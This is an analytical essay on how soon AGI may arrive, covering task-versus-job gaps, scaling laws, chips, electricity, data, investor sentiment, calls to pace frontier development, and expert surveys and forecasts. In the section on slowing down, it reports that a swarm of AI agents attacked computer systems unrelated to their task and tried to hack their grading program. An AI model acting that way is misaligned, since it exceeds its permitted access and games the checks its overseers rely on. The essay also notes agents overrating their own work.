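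The other stages of a project limit the gain as well. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work needed for a software release, and the rest is planning, testing, review and agreement on what to build. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the time per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of what it was. The team can then produce about 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only about 56%.

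### Doing tasks and holding a job

A job involves more than the tasks in its official description. The American government's O*NET database, which Wan and colleagues use, lists 17 tasks for software developers, including analyzing what users need and changing programs to fix errors. A developer also has to notice which of the 17 needs doing on a given day, remember why the team rejected an idea months earlier, and take a phone call when the system fails at night. A language model with frozen weights has to get much of this context from notes.

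In a test, the person who wrote the brief has already done part of the job by deciding that the problem was worth solving, gathering the files and specifying what would count as finished. An agent that can complete every brief it receives might still be unable to do this part well.

Workers can lose their jobs even when AI agents can do only some of their tasks. If agents can do half the tasks in a department of ten accountants, the company might keep six people and give each of them more of the work that agents can't do. Four accountants would lose their jobs, although no AI would have taken over an accountant's whole job. Job losses are therefore poor evidence that AGI has arrived, and continued employment is poor evidence that AI can't do the work.

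Running a business tests whether an AI system can hold a job. An AI agent that ran a shop in San Francisco lost money, according to its operator. Language models can do many of a shopkeeper's separate tasks, such as writing to suppliers and comparing prices. It is harder to make hundreds of such decisions serve one purpose while rent comes due every month. But many new shops with human managers lose money too, and we can't tell from one shop whether the agent did worse than a human beginner would have. Finding out would require comparing several similar shops, some with human managers, over at least a year.

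### Missing abilities, slow adoption or human review

One explanation for the gap between test scores and economic results is that people aren't yet using the abilities AI systems already have. Wan and colleagues had a language model simulate workers using a chatbot for their tasks, and estimated how much time each would save. They concluded that the models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 47% of occupations. But according to Anthropic's statistics, people made little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks with large predicted savings. Apart from chatbots' own limits, such as being unable to lift things, the main obstacles were privacy rules and companies' proprietary systems. For example, a hospital clerk may not be allowed to paste a patient's record into a chatbot to have it summarized.

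Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Many of those people may use it only for occasional questions, so this doesn't refute Wan and colleagues' figures. At OpenAI, though, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, according to TechRadar, and agents there still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour assignments. Slow adoption can't explain those failures, or the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the agents attempted every project.

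Judgment is one ability that AI systems still seem to lack. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models had been clearly below it a year earlier.

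Human review is a real bottleneck too, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 assignments of three hours each, the agent succeeds at 46%, and the researcher has to redo the failures from the beginning:

| Time to check each result | Agent's success rate | Researcher's total time |
|---|---|---|
| no agent | – | 300 hours |
| 30 minutes | 46% | 212 hours |
| 90 minutes | 46% | 312 hours |
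| 90 minutes | 80% | 210 hours |

If checking takes half an hour, the agent saves the researcher 88 hours. If it takes an hour and a half, the researcher would be better off without the agent. The last row shows that a more reliable agent would make even slow checking worthwhile. An agent that could flag its wrong results would also help, because the researcher could skip those. Current agents are poor at this. The Center for AI Safety found that they overrated their own work, so it added the second agent as a critic.

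Review is therefore a bottleneck partly because AI systems have limited ability, and removing the bottleneck wouldn't improve their work. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index examined every project that Fable 5 delivered and judged 84% worse than the professional's work.

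## Measured limits of computing power, data, energy and money

The judgment that agents lack might come with more scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling has helped fix many earlier weaknesses, but each further improvement takes more resources than the last. Chips, electricity, text or money could therefore run short before models reach AGI.

### What a scaling law predicts

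A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. Researchers train many models of different sizes and fit a curve to the results. They usually measure the error as loss, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over text it hasn't seen before. A model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have a loss of 1.94.

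The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who used their results to design a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- **L** is the predicted loss.
- **N** is the number of weights in the model, and **D** is the number of tokens in its training text.
- **E** is a floor of about 1.69. Even an infinitely large model with unlimited text couldn't get below it, because nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue.
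- **A, B, α and β** are constants fitted to more than 400 models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives them as about 406.4, 410.7, 0.34 and 0.28.

Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. For a model of this size, the loss formula has a model-size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163. Added to the formula's constant term, these give a predicted loss of 1.937.

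Now suppose the developer has ten times as much computing power. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model and its training text should grow in about equal proportions, so each grows by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. The two terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, and the loss falls to 1.865. Ten times the computing power has reduced the loss by less than 4%. Further tenfold increases do less:

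| Computing power | Weights | Tokens | Predicted loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each step removes about 29% of the remaining loss above the floor, so each improvement is smaller than the last but requires ten times the resources.

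The last row is only a rough guide because scaling laws are observed trends, not laws of nature, as Gary Marcus stresses in R&D World. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts the loss of large models from the results of smaller ones. The formula predicted poorly, and its errors grew as the difference in computing power between the smaller and larger models increased.

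### Lower loss and greater ability

A model's abilities can improve greatly even when its loss falls only slightly. In a company's annual report, most words are easy to guess from the words around them, but a model can predict the total at the bottom of a column only if it can add. A model that learns to add will improve on only a few tokens out of thousands, so its average loss will hardly change.

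Loss also doesn't reflect most of what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the phase of training that comes after text prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI measures loss on a different scale from Chinchilla's.

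| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text, but it scored well below o3, which had much more training in working through problems. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their text-prediction losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140.

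The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published losses, which measure how badly its models predict text, barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. They have fallen sharply since GPT-5.3. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during those years and tested on a fairly small sample. Abilities still improved during this time, and Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Progress Has Sped Up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Diminishing returns from predicting text are therefore real, but they don't show how fast the finished models will improve.

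### A projection from 2024

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
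|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays as signals pass through the system | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI's ranges are very wide, and its highest figure for data is more than 3,000 times its lowest. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a training run would cost.

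### Chips and memory

In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate was that by 2030 manufacturers could supply training runs with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. The two bottlenecks it identified were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, and the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor in one unit. Both were still in short supply in November 2026, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA).

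Memory limits the use of a model as well as its training. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs a trillion bytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so storing the model takes 13 of them, and users' conversations need additional memory. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) notes that this directly raises the cost per token. Developers often respond by training a smaller model on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe calls for, which takes extra computing power during training but reduces the amount needed each time somebody uses the model.

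A company may be able to train a larger model than it can afford to offer to customers. An expensive model can be worth running on a famous theorem, but not on ordinary office work.

### Electricity

Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024, on 16,000 H100s that needed about 27 megawatts. With the same chips and training time, the run that Epoch AI projected for 2030 would be 5,000 times as large and need 135 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts, compared with around 1 gigawatt for the factories that use the most power, such as aluminum smelters.

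The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). The IEA now projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, which would raise average power demand from 55 gigawatts to 114. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase, or roughly 44 gigawatts, and a 6-gigawatt training run would use about a seventh of that. The projected growth is about 16% a year, close to the 15% that Epoch AI assumed for American data centers in 2024.

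The world will therefore probably generate enough electricity for such a run, but getting it to one place is harder. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can support, and that not all will go ahead. Companies can build their own power stations or divide a training run among several sites, but new stations take years to build and equipment for them is scarce too. Epoch AI's choice of power as the first constraint still looks reasonable, at least for runs of that size.

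### Human text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion weights should be trained on about 216 trillion tokens of text. At the same ratio of tokens to weights, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need about 850 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected that amount to grow by half by 2030. At 1.3 tokens per word, the 2030 total would be nearly 1,000 trillion tokens, so the run would need most of the text on the indexed web, including a great deal of low-quality text.

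Developers can stretch the supply of training data by adding images, audio and video, which Epoch AI thought might triple it. They can also reuse text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, after which the benefit fades. Reinforcement learning needs little human text, because the model learns from its own attempts. It helps less with skills such as calming an angry customer, because no program can check the results and good records are scarce and often private.

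The web still has enough text to train models at the scale of recent ones. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 19 trillion tokens, although a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run may use several times that.

### Money

Investors became more doubtful in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of American shares, fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November 5 fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow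 data center construction. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4 and finished slightly below its level a month earlier.

Lower share prices make expansion more expensive. A company whose shares have lost a quarter of their value has to sell a third more of them to raise the same sum, and lenders are likely to ask for better terms. Companies with large profits can pay for data centers out of their own income, but AI developers depend more on investors. Anthropic, for example, had only recently managed two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

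Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, and a company can fail to make money from technology that works very well. If competition forces down the price of AI, for example, customers may get most of the benefit. The falls in share prices are therefore evidence about how much computing power companies will be able to buy in the next few years, but they provide little evidence about what a given amount of computing power can do.

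### Dettmers's argument from physics

In December 2025, Tim Dettmers argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that physical limits would soon end progress. Dettmers is a computer scientist known for ways of running large models on less memory, and much of the argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they help less with moving numbers across a chip, so memory now takes up nearly all of a chip's area. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, but they would sit idle because memory couldn't supply them with numbers fast enough.

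Dettmers contends that the performance per dollar of AI chips peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as storing numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 roughly doubles a chip's speed, and going to 4 bits can double it again, but there is little left to remove after that. Steady improvement through scaling requires exponentially more computing power. Better chips used to provide much of that growth, but Dettmers thinks it now has to come entirely from higher spending. By this reasoning, only one or two years of scaling remained at the end of 2025.

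Dan Fu, a researcher at the computing company Together AI, replied within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical speed, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. Fu added that the models available then had been trained on old hardware and did not yet reflect the newest clusters, which had more than 100,000 chips each.

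The unused 80% of the chips' capacity leaves less room for growth than it seems to. Using the chips perfectly, which nobody will achieve, would make training five times as fast. That equals about 14 months of growth at the fourfold annual rate that Epoch AI described. Dettmers could also argue that slow memory is one reason the chips sit idle. Fu was right about the new clusters, though. Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau, but AI models made large gains in mathematics, unfamiliar games and office work in 2026.

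Dettmers's forecast of one or two years runs until the end of 2027, so it could still prove right about scaling. But he has expected scaling to end early before. *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* discusses his earlier prediction that computing would reach its physical limits "within a couple of years" and that models would then improve little.

The larger gap in the argument is that an end to scaling would not make AGI impossible. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so general intelligence is evidently physically possible with very little energy. Dettmers holds that our brains are already as large as our food supply permits, but that would limit human intelligence, not what a data center with a power station can do. To rule out AGI, Dettmers would have to show that nobody will find a much better way to use existing chips.

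### Getting more from the same computing power

Chinchilla itself was such an improvement. DeepMind trained it with as many operations as Gopher, an earlier model, but gave it a quarter as many weights and trained it on more text. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60%.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that such gains in algorithmic efficiency total about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, researchers put models on one scale of ability, compare their scores with the computing power that went into them, and work out how much of the improvement the extra power explains. The rest comes from better software and training methods. At sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take under 2 × 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after. A developer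 using the same chips throughout would gain the equivalent of ten times the computing power about every 15 months.

According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of those advanced the frontier, which supports the idea that efficiency matters a great deal. If training runs had grown fourfold a year from Llama 3.1's 4 × 10^25 operations, the largest would have reached about 6 × 10^26 in 2026, more than six times what those Claude models took. The size of a company's largest training run has therefore become a poor guide to how good its models are. This doesn't refute Epoch AI's projection, which was about what would be feasible, not what every company would do.

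Efficiency can't completely replace computing power, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The sixfold estimate comes from years in which companies were also buying far more chips, so the rate might fall if they stopped. Dettmers expects it to fall anyway, because most new ideas in a mature field refine older ones and bring smaller gains each time.

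So far there is little sign that bottlenecks are slowing AI progress at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a review by METR, which had deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as AI models did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. It found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check that finding.

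Dettmers warns that if better software improves AI more than extra hardware does, data centers will become a liability to the companies that paid for them. That may well be true, but such software gains would make AGI cheaper to reach, so they are no reason to think that nobody will reach it.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers might also choose to go more slowly than their resources allow. In September 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

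Amodei wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits, followed by an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models, but he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

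Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed the slowdown.

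Some of the milder measures have gone ahead. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These commitments are voluntary and don't limit the speed of AI development. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would limit it, to prevent AI from taking over the development of its successors entirely.

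Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested basing a speed limit on pretraining loss, and Kaplan published the figures on loss and ability partly in reply. A cap on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable, and would encourage developers to rely even more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with outside audits and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads, which was 26% as of August, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). This measure is closer to what worries Amodei, but each company would have to decide what counts as leading.

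No country has yet put such a limit into law, and the companies that endorsed pacing have kept releasing stronger models. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 came out within nine days of each other in November.

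## What surveys and forecasts say about when AGI will come

Most forecasts of AGI assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. Even so, recent surveys and forecasts give central dates from 2027 to 2098. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from differences in who answered, when they answered, and how the question described the event.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

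The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. HLMI includes physical work, so it is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

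AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which there is a 50% chance that they could, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

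The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, whose dates the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years closer by October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The date for occupations moved further away before it came closer.

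Opinion seems to have changed less when the comparison starts from an older poll. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported answers from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll's definition was easier to meet, since it required a machine to do only most professions as well as a typical person, but the 50% date was already close to the one AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2024.

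### How the answers become a date

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of years and probabilities, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average all the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. That year is the middle of a very wide range. In the 2023 survey, for instance, the average chance of HLMI arriving reached 10% by 2027.

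AI Impacts asks half of its respondents to fill in years for given probabilities and the other half to fill in probabilities for given years. Both versions should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 people who filled in years reached 50% after 17 years, while people who filled in probabilities reached it after 34. The headline date of 2047 is therefore a blend of roughly 2040 and 2057. The drop since 2022 was still real, because AI Impacts used both versions each time, and even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

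The forecast also depends on how the answers are averaged. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 40% but the median is 20%, because the one high answer raises the mean without affecting the median. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recalculated the 2023 results with medians and more flexible curves, and pooled the questions about tasks and occupations. The 50% date became 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates are a fair summary of all the responses, but they fall between the results for two questions that should have had nearly the same answer.

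### Why occupations come 56 years after tasks

An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. AI Impacts puts the questions about tasks and occupations to different respondents, chosen at random, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the answers of two random groups of researchers shouldn't differ by decades, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they do.

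Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without major disruption. Someone who worries about a war might therefore give a later date in the question about occupations, though this seems unlikely to add half a century.

The order of the questions is a likelier cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. They therefore reach the main question with a hard case in mind, perhaps a child psychologist. Respondents asked about "every task" get no such prompt and may be picturing easier work, such as filling in spreadsheets. AI Impacts could test this by having some respondents name the hardest task they can think of before they answer the question about tasks.

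Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Impacts Survey* suggests another reason, which is that people expect society to keep machines out of at least one job. The survey instructions tell respondents to consider only feasibility, so anyone who reasoned this way was answering a different question. Respondents may also think of a task as work with a clear brief, and of an occupation as also including the work around it, such as deciding what needs doing. In that case the later date is closer to what an employer would want from AGI.

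Some of the gap between the dates for tasks and for full automation comes from how the answers are averaged. Under the original method, full automation doesn't reach an 80% chance in the combined 2023 answers until 2843, so some researchers must have given extremely late dates, which lower the average curve. AI Impacts found that people usually report the earlier date, the one for tasks.

### Scaling and breakthroughs

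Other surveys cover what it would take to build AGI. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with almost any arrival date, since a new approach could come next year or never, though it is often quoted as evidence that AGI won't arrive soon. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Much recent progress came from reinforcement learning on long problems, which some respondents might call scaling and others a new method.

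A smaller poll asked about both timing and method. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, gives these results:

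| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When will AGI arrive? | it already exists | 22.3% |
| | within two years | 24.3% |
| | in three to five years | 19.4% |
| | never | 3.9% |
| Does it need a fundamental breakthrough? | yes | 52.4% |
| | current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| | current methods are enough | 19.4% |

The 22.3% is 23 of the 103 respondents. Online polls seldom get a random sample, but even if this one did, the true share among similar researchers could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%.

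Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought that AGI existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought that it needed a breakthrough. At least 19 people must therefore have given both answers, and presumably they expect the breakthrough soon.

### A panel with a stricter definition

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same people. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, and members of the public also take part.

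The panel answered a question about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
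- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The word "every" makes this demanding, because a system that outdid nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but was an average screenwriter would not qualify. The cost condition is more lenient. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, the system could cost $300 an hour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

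Assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts think it is as likely as not to come by 2050. They put the chance of it arriving this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is half of that, or about 40%. By the same rough calculation, the chance is 20% by 2039, 50% by the late 2050s and 60% by 2065.

These dates are hard to reconcile with those from AI Impacts. HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it is in most respects harder to achieve than AGI as the panel defines it and should come later. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put it at 2042, and they answered more than a year earlier, when AI was much weaker. The difference must come largely from who was asked and what the questions were.

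The panel expected that by 2030 AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That is 20 years before its median date for AGI, which suggests its experts see the difficulty as lying beyond such tasks. They also gave a combined 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above the 20% chance of AGI by then implied by their other answers. Either many of them think AI could transform society without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, or they didn't compare their answers.

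The panel's question is also partly about opinion, since the answer depends on whether panelists will agree that AGI exists. An earlier LEAP question had a related problem. It asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert answered 23%. The report first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, and that 23% of the panel will misjudge it, would give the same answer. The institute corrected the report after a critic known as titotal pointed out the difference, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

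### Forecasts from November 2026

Several forecasters moved their dates much closer in November 2026. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Previously, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

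A superhuman AI researcher need not be AGI, because it might be unable to run a restaurant, for example. The group reasons that such an AI would quickly develop systems that could do such work. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, so they calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If recent gains in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, continue in a straight line, it reaches the superhuman level by the end of 2027. Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives a date of mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median date is February 2027.

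These methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most start from the same recent evidence about one or two companies. METR's range for the overall speedup was also wide, and at its low end of 1.3 times, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times. In the group's earlier model, a speedup of 1.7 times by November had a less than 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't established why that model was wrong.

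Their dates have also moved back and forth. In the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported little change less than three months before the jump in November. Swings of this size suggest that the next report could move the date again, though forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes.

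Others also moved their forecasts earlier. The forecasting group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). Dwarkesh Patel, who had considered the lack of continual learning a huge problem, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

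The researcher Ege Erdil was less persuaded. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil estimated a roughly 20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it could come late if, for example, written notes turn out to be a poor substitute for continual learning, or if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows research. He also separates when AI could do these jobs from when it actually does half of them, and sees only an even chance that the delay will be under ten years.

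| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI researchers, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
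| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | superhuman AI | about 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | full automation | 2040 |

Prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power, mostly fell between these extremes in early 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their central estimates were in the 2030s.

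### How past forecasts have fared

Early forecasts of AGI were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Forecasts made since 2024 have more often erred the other way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including some of his own for LEAP, with what happened over 18 months:

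| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
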